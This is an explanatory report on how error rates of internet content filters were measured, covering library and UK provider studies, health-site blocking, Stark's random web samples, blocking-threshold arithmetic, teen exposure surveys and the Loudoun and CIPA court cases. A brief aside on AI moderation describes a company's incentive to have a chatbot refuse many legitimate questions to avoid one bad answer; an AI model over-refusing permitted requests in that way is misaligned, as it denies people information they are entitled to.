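The court objected to both because the pages were neither a random sample nor representative of what library patrons visit. Edelman showed that the choice of pages could affect the results. He searched Google for "free adult sex", one of the phrases eTesting Labs had used, and ran 795 results through the filters. On average, they blocked 86 percent of the first hundred and 79 percent of the last hundred or so. The first fifty were the only results on which they did as well as eTesting Labs had reported. Vendors used search engines too,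 so a tester who takes the top results is checking a filter on the pages its vendor is most likely to have seen.

### A larger test in Britain

*An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters* (Rowe and King, 2015) reports on automated tests by the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organization. The group set up a filtered connection with each of the country's main home and mobile internet providers and used software to request pages through all of them. The software started with the 100,000 most popular websites and added any addresses the public submitted. By the end of March 2015, it had made about 6.3 million requests.

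There were too many sites to review by hand, so Rowe and King took each site's subject from DMOZ, a volunteer-maintained web directory. They used each provider's documentation to work out which subjects its default settings were supposed to block, and counted a block on any other subject as an error.

The study reports that the filters wrongly blocked between 2 percent (the mobile provider EE) and 6 percent (BT) of pages. But its results table gives false-positive rates of 0.002 to 0.006, which is 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The correlation scores in the same table fit only the smaller values, so the reported percentages seem to be ten times too high. The miss rates, which run from 30 percent for O2 to 82 percent for TalkTalk, do not have this problem.

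Rowe and King do not state what share of blocked pages were harmless, but it can be calculated from their precision figures. It ranged from 52 percent for TalkTalk to 92 percent for Vodafone. BT's filter blocked only 0.6 percent of harmless pages, yet 58 percent of the pages it blocked were harmless. This happened because harmful pages were rare, at about 0.7 percent of all pages based on BT's figures.

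The shares of wrong blocks are probably somewhat too high. BT and three other providers blocked hate and self-harm sites by default, but Rowe and King found no DMOZ category to match these sites, so their method could count a correct block of a hate site as a mistake.

The main results are as follows:

| Study | Pages tested | Rule that defined an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnell, Tacoma | 836 sites that Cyber Patrol blocked, August 2001 | Vendor's category | 6.34% of blocked sites wrong |
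| Finnell, Westerville | 185 sites that Websense blocked, October 2001 | Vendor's category | 14.59% of blocked sites wrong |
| Finnell, Greenville | 1,674 sites that N2H2 blocked, August 2001 | Vendor's category | 5.41% of blocked sites wrong; about 9% before corrections |
| Biek, Tacoma | 786 of 3,733 blocks, October 2000 | Vendor's category; library policy | 2% of blocks wrong; 4% |
| Edelman and Janes | 699 of about 6,800 suspect blocks | Fit for a library | 68% of suspect blocks wrong |
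| eTesting Labs | 197 pornographic and 99 harmless sites | Justice Department's reading of CIPA | 0–9% of harmless sites blocked; up to 24% of pornographic sites missed |
| Haselton | 1,000 .com domains for each filter | Pornographic or not | 20–82% of blocked sites wrong |
| EFF | 618 blocked pages from curriculum searches | CIPA | 97–99% of blocked pages wrong |
| Burt | Logs of filtered web use | Judgment of Burt or the Censorware Project | 0.019–0.073% of all visited pages wrongly blocked |
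| Rowe and King | About 6.3 million requests | Provider's default categories | 0.2–0.6% of harmless pages blocked (2–6% in their text); 30–82% missed |

### Why the results run from under 0.1 percent to 99 percent

The largest differences in error rates come from researchers' choice of denominator. Burt divided wrong blocks by all the pages that anyone visited, which gives almost any filter a low error rate. According to his testimony, the filter in one library system, in Cincinnati, blocked 19,837 pages while patrons viewed 3,717,383. Even if every block had been a mistake, his method would have produced an error rate of 0.53 percent.

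Burt's figure is still useful because nearly all the pages that library patrons open are harmless, which makes it close to a false-positive rate. At 0.073 percent, a patron would run into a wrong block about once in 1,400 pages. But the figure doesn't show what share of the filter's blocks were wrong. Haselton's test allows both calculations. Cyber Patrol wrongly blocked 17 of his 1,000 domains, or 1.7 percent of everything he tested and 81 percent of everything it blocked.

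Pages that nobody can judge cause a similar but smaller problem. Burt sorted the blocks in one set of logs when they were about six months old. He found that 85 percent were pornographic or otherwise sexual sites and 2 percent had no sexual content. He could not classify the remaining 13 percent, because the links were dead or the addresses led only to stray images and banners. Karen Schneider, a librarian who had run her own filter tests, counted these as errors too and got an error rate of 15 percent. Burt replied that the rate was 2 percent. The true rate could have been anywhere between the two.

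Researchers also used different rules to decide which blocks were wrong. EFF's error rate of 97 to 99 percent falls to between a third and a half when blocks are judged by the vendor's own categories. The higher figure mostly measures how much the filters blocked beyond what the statute required. Bess, for example, blocked a school's page about its community partners because the school used Tripod, a free web host, and Bess had a category for free pages.

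Finnell counted a block as correct if the site as a whole fit the category, while EFF judged each page on its own. An interview with a politician on Playboy's site would be a correct block for Finnell and an error for EFF. The court noted that Finnell's error rates would also have been much higher under CIPA's definitions for adults, since the three libraries blocked images of full nudity and other legal material.

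The choice of pages affects the wrong-block share mainly by changing how much of the sample is pornography. Searches on school subjects turn up very little, which raises the share. Some library patrons looked for pornography, presumably mostly on well-known sites that vendors had already listed correctly. Haselton's domains included very few of these sites, and his test gave an obscure site the same weight as a busy one. This is probably the main reason Cyber Patrol's wrong-block share was 81 percent in his test and 6 percent in Finnell's.

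In Britain, Rowe and King found that the filters became less accurate during the test, particularly those of the home broadband providers. They thought this was probably because the public had begun submitting less mainstream sites, which the filters could not categorize well.

An average can also hide large differences between subjects. In 2001, Sylvie Brunessaux and colleagues tested ten filters for a European Commission project. According to Heins and colleagues, the filters blocked 9 percent of the non-pornographic sites overall, but 19 percent of those on sex education and 22 percent of those on gay and lesbian issues. News sites, search engines and children's pages, which are easy to classify, brought the average down. The same filters would have scored better if the test had included more of these easy sites. Philip Stark's later random samples and the Kaiser Family Foundation's tests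 of health sites partly address this problem.

### How missed pornography came to look like 1 percent

Finnell also estimated underblocking. He found that the filter should have blocked one of 159 sites it had let through in the Westerville logs, or 0.6 percent. In Greenville, he found three in 254, or 1.2 percent. These figures suggest that the filters caught almost everything they should have blocked.

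But Finnell divided the missed sites by all the sites that got through, nearly all of which were harmless, when he should have divided them by all the sites that should have been blocked. The court gave an example in which a log contains 1,010 sites, 10 of them pornographic, and the filter blocks 8 of the 10 and nothing else. The filter has missed 2 of the 10 pornographic sites, or 20 percent. By Finnell's method, it has missed 2 of the 1,002 sites that it let through, or 0.2 percent.

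Heins and colleagues described an extreme case in which a filter that blocks nothing is tested on 99 harmless sites and one pornographic one. Finnell's method would give this filter an underblocking rate of 1 percent, even though it missed the only pornographic site.

Finnell's Greenville numbers are compatible with a wide range of miss rates. If patrons there opened 50,000 different sites that the filter let through, and 1.2 percent of these were misses, the filter missed about 600 sites. Finnell counted 1,520 correct blocks, so the filter would have missed 600 of the 2,120 sites it should have blocked, or 28 percent. If patrons had opened 200,000 different sites, the miss rate would be 61 percent. The 1.2 percent figure is also based on only three sites, so the true share of misses among the sites let through could have been close to zero or twice as high.

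The court did not credit Finnell's underblocking estimates. The government's own witnesses, librarians from Greenville, Tacoma and Westerville, testified that pornography got through the filters.

### How to measure, and who was measuring

Mistakes like these led Resnick, Hansen and Richardson to write *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (2004). As Heins and colleagues summarize the paper's advice, testers should collect pages by a procedure others could repeat, such as taking every site that a group of users visited, and should collect enough pages in each category they plan to report on. People should classify the pages independently of the filter, using the standard being tested, so a test of CIPA compliance needs CIPA's definitions.

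Resnick and colleagues also wanted researchers to specify which error rate they were reporting. In their example, two filters are tested on a set that includes 100 acceptable sites. One filter blocks 99 of the acceptable sites and 99 bad ones, while the other blocks one of each. Half of each filter's blocks are wrong, but the first filter blocks 99% of the acceptable sites and the second blocks 1%. Resnick and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how much information readers lose by the false-positive rate, which is the share of acceptable sites that a filter blocks. They added that a tester can raise or lower the share of blocks that are wrong just by changing how many acceptable sites are in the test.

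No study in the table follows all of this advice. Haselton's choice of domains was easy to repeat, but he had too few blocks. Finnell's logs recorded what people really looked for, but he kept no copies and miscalculated the misses. The eTesting Labs method fails at the first step, because nobody else following the same links would end up with the same list.

Heins and colleagues doubted that even a carefully measured error rate was of much use. They argued that on a web of billions of pages, a 1 percent error rate means millions of wrongly blocked pages, and that a blocked page may be the one a reader needs. They preferred studies that describe what filters block. They are right that one health site can't always replace another, and no percentage captures that. But a library choosing between products would want to know whether a filter blocks one harmless page in 100 or one in 10,000, and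 a list of examples can't show that.

Almost everyone who ran these tests had a stake in the outcome. Burt represented N2H2, and the lowest of his three rates was for N2H2's product. The Justice Department paid for the eTesting Labs study, and the plaintiffs hired Edelman and Janes. Richard King, who wrote the British study with Matthew Rowe, worked for the Open Rights Group. Resnick meant his advice for everyone, but a library district defending its filter in court later paid him, as he disclosed in *Bradburn et al v. North Central Regional Library District*.

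Haselton was the most open about his bias. He described himself as "biased in general against the idea of filtering" and said that researchers should design their experiments so that their opinions can't influence the results. His list of .com domains prevented his opinion from influencing the choice of pages, but not the decision about which ones were pornographic. That decision left little room for bias in at least one of the errors he reported, a blocked site that sold vinegar.

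These interests affected how people calculated error rates more than how they counted errors. Vendors and their allies tended to divide the number of wrongly blocked pages by all the pages visited, while campaigners tended to divide it by the pages blocked. Burt was willing to use the Censorware Project's count of SmartFilter's mistakes, and he reported that Hunter and Schneider, who sat on the same panel, did not dispute his rates. Better measurement could not have settled their disagreement with him, because Hunter answered that even a filter that was 99.999 percent accurate would be unconstitutional, and Schneider had argued earlier that no level of censorship of protected speech was tolerable.

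The government's expert, using the vendors' definitions, found that about 5 to 15 percent of the blocked sites in three libraries were mistakes. This figure is easier to trust because he had every reason to want a lower one. Most of the known flaws in his method also made the number too low.

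## Did stricter filters protect better, and at what cost?

Most of the tests described so far ran each filter at a single setting, but schools and libraries can choose how many of a vendor's categories to block, and parents can choose between stricter and milder products. Two studies from the 2000s show what customers gained and lost from stricter filtering. One tested the same filters on the same sites at up to three settings. The other drew random samples from search engines, so it can be used to estimate how many of a filter's blocks would be mistakes on the Web as a whole.

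### The same sites at three settings

The Kaiser Family Foundation, a nonprofit health research group, wanted to know how much filters limited teenagers' access to health information. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) studied this for the foundation in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They imitated a teenager's searches, running 24 on health topics and six for pornography, and sorted the 3,987 results into health information (2,467), pornography (516) and everything else (1,004). A separate list of leading health sites for teenagers added another 586. They tested six filters common in schools and libraries and one home filter, each at two or three settings.

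According to the Communication Initiative's *Digital Pulse*, which summarizes the full report, the researchers modeled the intermediate setting on a statewide school network. For the strictest setting, they turned on every category that a school or library might plausibly want to block.

| Setting | Categories switched on | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Pornography only | 1.4% | 87% |
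| Intermediate | Also nudity, drugs, hate material and similar topics | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | Also tobacco, swimsuits, dating and many others | 24% | 91% |

These averages, applied to all 3,053 health sites and 516 pornographic sites, mean that the intermediate setting blocked about 110 more health sites and 15 more pornographic sites than the mildest setting. The strictest setting blocked a further 580 health sites but only about five more pornographic sites.

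The stricter settings switched on more lists of sites but didn't make the filters more likely to block doubtful pages, which helps explain the small gain. A list of dating or tobacco sites stops pornography only if the vendor has put a pornographic site on it. Many of the extra blocks were not errors in the sense used here, since a page about nicotine addiction arguably belongs in a tobacco category. The student still loses the page, but the 24 percent mainly reflects how much the schools' rules could cover. The 1.4 percent is a better measure of the filters' accuracy, because a filter set to block only pornography should not block a health site.

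An operator of an AI system can also tighten moderation in two ways, by forbidding more topics or by lowering the threshold for blocking material on a topic it already forbids. The Kaiser results are evidence about forbidding more topics, but they don't show how much more harmful material a classifier would catch at a lower threshold.

The choice of setting mattered much more than the choice of product. At the mildest setting, the products blocked between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of health sites and between 84 and 90 percent of pornography. The pornography figures may be too high, because the researchers found the sites through search engines, as vendors often did.

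The wrong blocks were also concentrated in a few subjects. For searches on "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", the filters blocked about one health site in ten at the mildest setting. At the intermediate setting they blocked 20 to 27 percent of results, depending on the term, according to *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (PBS NewsHour, 2002). *Internet Filters Block Many Useful Sites, Study Finds* (Schwartz, The New York Times, 2002) gives 9 percent for safe-sex sites at the mildest setting and 50 percent at the strictest. These figures are rougher than the overall averages because each health search returned only about 130 results on average, so one in ten is about a dozen sites.

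The products also disagreed about which of these sites to block. At the mildest setting, 33 percent of the safe-sex sites were blocked by at least one product, and at the strictest, 91 percent were. A page that loaded at one school could therefore be blocked at another, even if both schools had chosen to block only pornography.

The blocked pages included a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page on sexually transmitted diseases, a Food and Drug Administration page on how often birth control fails, and Princeton University's site on emergency contraception, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*. Government Technology reported that even at its mildest setting, Symantec's filter blocked a National Institutes of Health fact sheet about herpes.

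Richardson and colleagues called the loss at the mildest setting a relatively minor impediment for general health information. That seems right for a student researching diabetes, who can open the next result, but less convincing for one looking up condoms. Even low blocking rates also add up over many searches. In an earlier Kaiser survey, nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said a filter had blocked them from a site they considered non-pornographic. Richardson also pointed out that people without internet access at home, who depend most on school and library computers, are at the highest risk of some of the medical problems they might want to read about.

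The researchers telephoned 20 school districts and library systems to ask how they set their filters. Schwartz reported that only one of the school systems, which together taught half a million students, used the least restrictive setting, which blocked the least health information. The sample was small, and the other school systems did not necessarily use the strictest setting. But they all used settings that blocked more health information, and those settings blocked three or four percentage points more pornography.

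Both sides in the filtering debate found something to like in the study. Burt, by then a spokesman for N2H2, praised it for recognizing that configuration matters. Judith Krug of the American Library Association replied that filters were fine for parents at home but not for institutions that might be the only place where a child could get the information. Resnick wanted schools and libraries to choose their settings through a "public and open process". His suggestion follows from the results, since the person who chooses which categories to block has more influence on what students can read than the person who picks the product.

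### A random sample of the Web

The Kaiser researchers chose the search terms, so their study can't show how common pornography is on the Web or how often a filter blocks an ordinary page. A study done for the US Justice Department provides estimates of both. The department was defending the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA), which would have required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages. To win, it had to show that no less restrictive measure would be enough, and filters were the obvious alternative. The department had defended filters in the CIPA case, but this time its argument was stronger if they performed badly.

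The statistician Philip Stark designed the study and describes it in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*. The department used subpoenas to get data from the search companies, over Google's objections. Stark had three kinds of sample:

- random pages from the indexes of Google (2006) and MSN (2005), which are pages that people might find;
- the first ten results for a random sample of searches, drawn from about 1.3 billion that people had made on AOL, MSN and Yahoo in one week;
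- the first ten results for each of the 685 most popular searches over about three months, as recorded by the company Wordtracker.

A team led by Paul Mewett at the consulting firm CRA International opened 63,105 of the 68,150 pages it tried. It classified 60,833 as clean, meaning they had no nudity or reference to sex, and 1,382 as adult entertainment. The other 890 fell in between and included pages that showed genitals in an artistic or educational context.

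Stark measured overblocking only on clean pages, which should have been easy to classify. Advice about condoms would not have counted as clean because it refers to sex, so his rates leave out the kind of page that was hardest for filters to classify in the Kaiser study.

About 1.1 percent of the pages in each index were adult entertainment. The strictest filter by most measures was AOL's "Mature Teen" setting. In the Google sample it blocked 91.1 percent of the adult pages and 22.6 percent of the clean ones. For 100,000 pages from that index, treating every page that isn't adult as clean, the calculation is:

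- Adult pages: 1.1% of 100,000 = 1,100, of which the filter blocks 91.1%, or about 1,000.
- Clean pages: 98,900, of which the filter blocks 22.6%, or about 22,400.

The filter therefore blocks about 22 clean pages for every adult page it blocks, so 96 percent of its blocks are mistakes. The share of adult pages it stopped, 91 percent, does not reflect these mistakes.

The ratio falls sharply in the samples where adult pages are more common:

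| Source of pages | Adult share | Adult pages blocked, per 100,000 | Clean pages blocked, per 100,000 | Clean pages blocked for each adult page (Stark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and MSN indexes | 1.1% | about 1,000 | 22,400–23,300 | 22–23 |
| Sample of all searches | 1.7% | about 1,600 | 12,300 | 7.6 |
| Most popular searches | 14.1% | about 13,900 | 16,800 | 1.1 |

The counts in the last row give a ratio of 1.2 instead of Stark's 1.1, perhaps because popular searches returned more of the in-between pages, which the simple calculation treats as clean. AOL's filter blocked about the same share of clean pages in the popular searches (19.6 percent) as in the indexes. If only 1.1 percent of the popular results had been adult pages, the ratio would have been about 18. Nearly all of the improvement from 22 to 1.1 therefore came from the higher share of pornography in the popular results,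 not from a more accurate filter.

AOL intentionally blocked some pages without sexual content, because its settings were based on age and Mature Teen also covered violent content. But violent pages can hardly make up more than a fifth of the Web, so this explains only part of AOL's result.

A much milder filter was Norton's. With custom settings, it blocked only 0.9 percent of the clean pages in the Google sample, but it missed 58.4 percent of the adult ones. SafeEyes fell between the two, with 3.3 percent of clean pages blocked and 16.2 percent of adult pages missed. Per 100,000 pages from the Google index, the three compare as follows:

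| Filter | Adult pages blocked (of 1,100) | Clean pages blocked (of 98,900) | Wrong-block share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton, custom settings | about 460 | about 900 | 66% |
| SafeEyes | about 920 | about 3,300 | 78% |
| AOL Mature Teen | about 1,000 | about 22,400 | 96% |

Even Norton, which allowed more than 99 percent of clean pages, would block about two clean pages for each adult one. On the popular searches, it blocked 2.9 percent of clean results and missed 10.2 percent of adult ones, so only about one in six of its blocks would be a mistake. These better results support Burt's argument that vendors can identify the pornography most people come across. They mainly missed pornography in the less visited parts of the Web.

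The same arithmetic helps explain why earlier testers reported such different error rates for Cyber Patrol. In Stark's Google sample, the filter blocked 1.4 percent of clean pages and missed 31 percent of adult ones, which implies that about 65 percent of its blocks across the index would be wrong. On the popular searches, the figure would be about 37 percent.

Strictness doesn't explain all the differences between products. Verizon's filter missed 42 percent of the adult pages in the Google sample and blocked 9.4 percent of the clean ones, so it did worse than SafeEyes on both measures. The trade-off between missing adult pages and blocking clean ones is unavoidable only among products that are already good.

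### When is it worth blocking?

Once a filter can't reduce one error without increasing the other, its operator has to decide how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a particular page is harmful. Let C_block measure how bad it is to block a harmless page, and C_miss how bad it is to let a harmful one through. Assume correct decisions count as zero on the same scale.

Blocking the page is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

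p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

If missing a pornographic page and wrongly blocking a harmless one are equally bad, a filter should block any page that is more than 50 percent likely to be pornographic. If an elementary school considers a miss 19 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5 percent. The school should then block a page that has a 6 percent chance of being pornographic, even though 94 of every 100 such pages are harmless.

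For email, by contrast, losing a legitimate message is usually worse than seeing an unwanted one. If it is nine times as bad, a spam filter should remove a message only when the probability of spam is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 percent. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) compares two spam filters with the same overall accuracy of 99.27 percent. One loses 1 in 1,000 legitimate messages and the other nearly 1 in 40. Most people would choose the first, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

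The rule also applies to choosing between whole products. An operator should switch to a stricter filter if it adds fewer than C_miss ÷ C_block wrong blocks for each extra harmful page it catches. By the figures above, replacing Norton with SafeEyes blocks about 460 more adult pages and 2,400 more clean ones, or five clean pages for each adult page. Replacing SafeEyes with AOL blocks only 80 more adult pages and about 19,000 more clean ones, or roughly 240 for each. A parent who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong block should therefore choose SafeEyes over both of the others. AOL's filter makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is at least about 240 times as bad. That ratio is rough because the Google sample contained only about 110 adult pages, but the larger MSN sample gives a similar ratio of about 280.

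Applying the rule to a classifier's scores requires p to be the probability of harm in the traffic the classifier will meet. Suppose a company develops a classifier on a test collection that is half pornography, and nine in ten pages scoring 0.9 in that collection are pornographic, which is odds of 9 to 1. On the open Web, where adult pages are 1.1 percent of the total, the odds for a page with the same score are 9 × (1.1 ÷ 98.9), or about 1 to 10, which is a probability of 9 percent. An operator who read the score as a 90 percent probability and blocked those pages would block about ten harmless pages for every pornographic one.

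The harm from a wrong decision can be harder to estimate than the probability, partly because different people bear it. CIPA penalizes a school for failing to filter but not for blocking too much. Parents may be angry if a child sees pornography, while a student who needed a blocked page about contraception may never complain. From the school's point of view, C_block is close to zero, so a very low threshold or a very long list of blocked categories can look sensible. This may be why so few schools in the Kaiser survey used the mildest setting, though the survey didn't collect their reasons. A company that expects more trouble over one dangerous chatbot answer than over a thousand refused questions has the same incentive to block too much.

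An operator can also reduce the harm from errors without changing how often they happen. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* recommends easy appeals, quick overrides and corrections. If a librarian can unblock a page in ten seconds, a wrong block does little harm and a lower blocking threshold is easier to justify. Without an override, the same threshold may do more harm than good. The harm also varies by subject. Wrongly blocking a page about suicide prevention hurts a student more than wrongly blocking a game, so the two subjects need different thresholds.

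### Did young people see less?

Parents want to know whether a filter means their children see less adult material. A low miss rate doesn't guarantee that, because misses accumulate. In Stark's sample of all searches, AOL's filter let through only 6.2 percent of the adult results, but because one search returns several results, it let through at least one adult page in 15.6 percent of the searches that returned any. The effect is larger over a year. If a filter misses one pornographic page in ten, a teenager who comes across ten such pages has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one, assuming the misses are independent.

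Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute looked directly for an effect on children. Their more encouraging result comes from a 2010 European survey. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) analyzed answers from 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, in 24 European countries and Turkey. Parents said whether they used any tool to block or filter websites. Children reported in a confidential questionnaire whether they had seen nudity, "private parts", people having sex or violent sex online in the past year.

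In homes without a filter, 23 percent of the children had seen at least one of these, compared with 16 percent in homes with a filter. At that difference of 7 percentage points, about 15 households had to use a filter for one more child to avoid such material for a year. For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 households for nudity to 77 for violent pornography. Przybylski and Nash had set a standard, borrowed from medicine, that a useful filter should need fewer than ten households, so they called the benefit practically insignificant.

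That conclusion depends heavily on the standard. Going from 23 to 16 percent is a reduction of more than a quarter, and a parent who gets a filter free with a broadband subscription might reasonably think it worthwhile. The better reason to doubt that filters helped is that the comparison did not adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds, and only 7.5 percent of the 11-year-olds had seen sexual material, compared with 35.4 percent of the 16-year-olds. If filters had no effect, the age pattern alone would have produced a gap of about 3 points, assuming similar numbers of children at each age. That leaves about 4 points that filters might explain, or one child spared for every 25 or so households.

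*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017) used interviews with 515 children aged 12 to 15 and their parents in Britain. By the time of the interviews, in 2015, the major internet providers were offering filters that covered the whole home network. Of the 108 children with such a filter, 24 (22 percent) reported at least one bad experience online in the past year, compared with 38 of the 264 without one (14 percent). Przybylski and Nash had expected the opposite, but the gap could have arisen by chance (p = 0.066). Another 123 parents did not know whether they had a filter of this kind. The results were no different for the roughly one in ten children who knew how to switch filters off.

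Przybylski and Nash went too far in calling this convincing evidence that the filters did not work. Their seven kinds of bad experience included impersonation, stolen passwords, fraud and messages from strangers, and a filter that blocks websites can do little about most of these. Only one item, sexual content that made the child uncomfortable, was clearly something filters are meant to prevent. Five children with filters and five without reported it, which is too few to tell a modest benefit from none. Their Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for two hypotheses, favored "no effect" over their prediction by about 6 to 1 on this item, but by only 1.4 to 1 for bad experiences overall, a result they classed as equivocal.

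Their 2018 paper includes a better-designed British survey of 1,004 teenagers aged 14 and 15 and their parents. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, asked specifically about sexual material, and had parents leave the room. By then nearly half of the parents used filters. Among teenagers with a filter, 39 percent had seen sexual material in the past six months, the same share as among those without one. Because the teenagers were so close in age, age differences probably didn't hide a benefit from filtering.

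With a sample this size, that comparison has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The survey therefore rules out a benefit as large as the 10 points Przybylski and Nash had set as their standard, but not the benefit of about 4 points that might remain in the 2010 data. Their description of filters as "entirely ineffective" is stronger than these results support.

One result in the same survey went in the opposite direction. Fourteen percent of the teenagers in filtered homes had seen violent pornography, compared with 7 percent in unfiltered ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The filters probably didn't cause this. More likely, some parents turned on a filter after finding out what their child had been watching. If so, filters would also look less effective than they are, because the children most likely to see pornography would be overrepresented among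 those with filters. None of the three surveys can separate the effect of filters on what children see from the effect of what children see on parents' use of filters, and Przybylski and Nash recommended randomized trials for this reason.

The surveys also combine children who stumbled on sexual material with those who went looking for it. A filter should do more for the first group, since a determined teenager can use a friend's phone. Przybylski and Nash cite two studies of American data from 2005, before smartphones were common, that tentatively suggest filters reduced unwanted exposure. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents' Exposure* notes that accidental viewing may be more harmful than deliberate viewing because of the shock. So a filter that mostly prevented accidents could be worth having even if the total number of teenagers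 who had seen pornography barely changed.

AI moderation would also protect less if people could get the same material elsewhere. A classifier may stop 90 percent of harmful answers from one chatbot, but this reduces harm by 90 percent only if the people it stops don't get the answer from another model or a website. The reduction in harm should be closer to 90 percent for material that is hard to find elsewhere.

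Przybylski and Nash questioned whether mandatory filtering in schools was still worth its cost, but their data cover only home filters. School filters may be harder to avoid because a school controls its own network and computers, though it has less control over phones with a mobile connection. In a survey covered by Education Week (2023), about 24 percent of boys and 20 percent of girls said they had looked at pornography while physically in school, more than two decades after Congress passed CIPA. The figures don't show how many of these students used the school's network, or how many more would have looked without a filter.

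## What did the courts make of filter errors?

American courts began hearing evidence about filter errors in 1998, two years before Congress passed CIPA. No court in the main cases set an error rate above which a filter becomes unlawful. Judges mostly asked what to compare a filter to and whether an adult could have it turned off, and they weighed the errors according to the answers.

These cases arose under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It applies to public libraries and public schools because they are part of the government, and courts have long read it to protect a right to receive information as well as a right to speak. Courts examine some restrictions more closely than others. Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and that no alternative would restrict less speech.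 Under the most lenient review, the rule only has to be reasonable. Governments usually lose under the first standard and win under the second, so much of the argument was about which one to use.

### A county library in Virginia

In October 1997, the library board of Loudoun County, Virginia, adopted a "Policy on Internet Sexual Harassment". The board put X-Stop, a commercial filter, on every library computer to block child pornography, obscenity and material harmful to juveniles, even when an adult was using the machine. A group of residents sued, and several publishers whose sites X-Stop had blocked joined them.

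The board argued that blocking a site was like deciding not to buy a book, and that the First Amendment did not limit such decisions at all. At a hearing, its lawyers said that a library could even exclude works because African-Americans had written them. Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected the comparison in an April 1998 ruling, most of which appears in the ACLU's *Highlights in Loudoun Mainstream v. Board of Trustees*. A library spends money and shelf space on each book it adds, but it gets the whole internet for one price and pays extra to block parts of it. She thought the board was more like a librarian who buys an encyclopedia and then cuts out some articles. In her view, blocking therefore removed material the library already had, so she applied strict scrutiny.

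David Burt, the board's own expert and later a witness for N2H2, had undercut the board's argument by writing that filtering "cannot be rightly compared to 'selection'" because it actively excludes certain content. Brinkema quoted him that November in her final decision for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Mainstream Loudoun v. Bd. of Trustees of Loudoun* (1998).

Patrons who wanted a site unblocked had to submit a written request with their name and a reason. The library had approved every request so far, but it had no deadline for answering and no procedure for telling patrons the result. Brinkema compared this to a law the Supreme Court had struck down in 1965, which required people to return a card before the Post Office would deliver mail the government considered communist propaganda. She thought Loudoun's system might discourage readers even more, because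 postal workers had to grant every request, while librarians could refuse.

Brinkema struck down the policy. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, she pointed to less restrictive options, including privacy screens, filters on only some computers, and filters that staff could turn off for adults.

The plaintiffs won without having to measure X-Stop's error rate, because the policy limited adults to what was fit for children and would have failed even with a perfect filter. Both sides agreed that X-Stop blocked some sites the policy did not cover. These errors mattered more to the question of who could sue. The library had unblocked three of the publishers' sites and argued that those publishers no longer had a complaint. Brinkema let them continue, because the library did not know how X-Stop chose sites and could not show that it wouldn't block theirs again.

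### The CIPA trial court

In the CIPA case, Congress had made the decision to filter. The plaintiffs challenged the statute on its face, which means they asked the court to strike down its library provisions everywhere, not just to stop one library from misusing them.

Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) it can't use them to induce recipients to violate the Constitution. The United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania therefore had to decide whether a public library that obeyed CIPA would violate its patrons' rights.

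The government, like the Loudoun board, compared filtering to choosing books. It admitted that filters made mistakes but argued that a library acted reasonably if its filter caught most of what it was meant to. The three judges disagreed. They reasoned that a library offering internet access lets almost anyone communicate with its patrons on almost any subject, much as a city does when it opens a park to speakers. They concluded that excluding some of those speakers because of what they say calls for strict scrutiny.

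Once the judges had chosen that standard, they decided the case largely on the evidence of filter errors. They accepted Nunberg's testimony that no filter could block most of the material CIPA covers without also blocking a substantial amount of other material. They reasoned that blocking lawful pages by mistake served no legitimate purpose, so the law was not narrowly tailored. Because the exact error rate hardly mattered, they did not have to choose between Finnell's 6 percent and Nunberg's 50 percent.

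They also found that libraries had other ways to protect patrons. A library could forbid illegal material and penalize people who broke the rule, require a parent's consent before a child used an unfiltered computer, or put children's computers where staff could see them. It could also install privacy screens or recessed monitors for adults who didn't want to see pornography on other patrons' screens.

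Finally, the government argued that librarians could unblock pages or turn off the filter. The court found that librarians did so when patrons asked, but that many patrons would be too embarrassed to ask or would want to stay anonymous. Unblocking could also take days, and branch libraries often had too few staff to do it.

### The Supreme Court reverses

In June 2003, the Supreme Court upheld CIPA by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association*. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a plurality of four justices, the largest group on the winning side but short of the five needed for a majority. Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but each gave his own reasons.

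Rehnquist accepted the comparison between filtering and choosing print materials, which the lower courts had rejected. He wrote that libraries have never tried to offer everything and that most already leave pornography out of their print collections. Courts don't apply strict scrutiny to those choices, so he argued that they shouldn't apply it when a library makes the same choice online. He also denied that a library's internet access is a public forum, since libraries offer it to help people learn, not to give web publishers a place to speak. The Washington Supreme Court later followed his reasoning, and quoted much of it, in *Bradburn v. N. Cent. Reg'l Library Dist* (2010).

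The trial court had objected that librarians choose books one by one but never look at most of what a filter blocks. Rehnquist replied that no library could review the whole internet page by page. He reasoned that offering only staff-approved pages would deprive patrons of far more than a filter did, so libraries could reasonably exclude whole categories.

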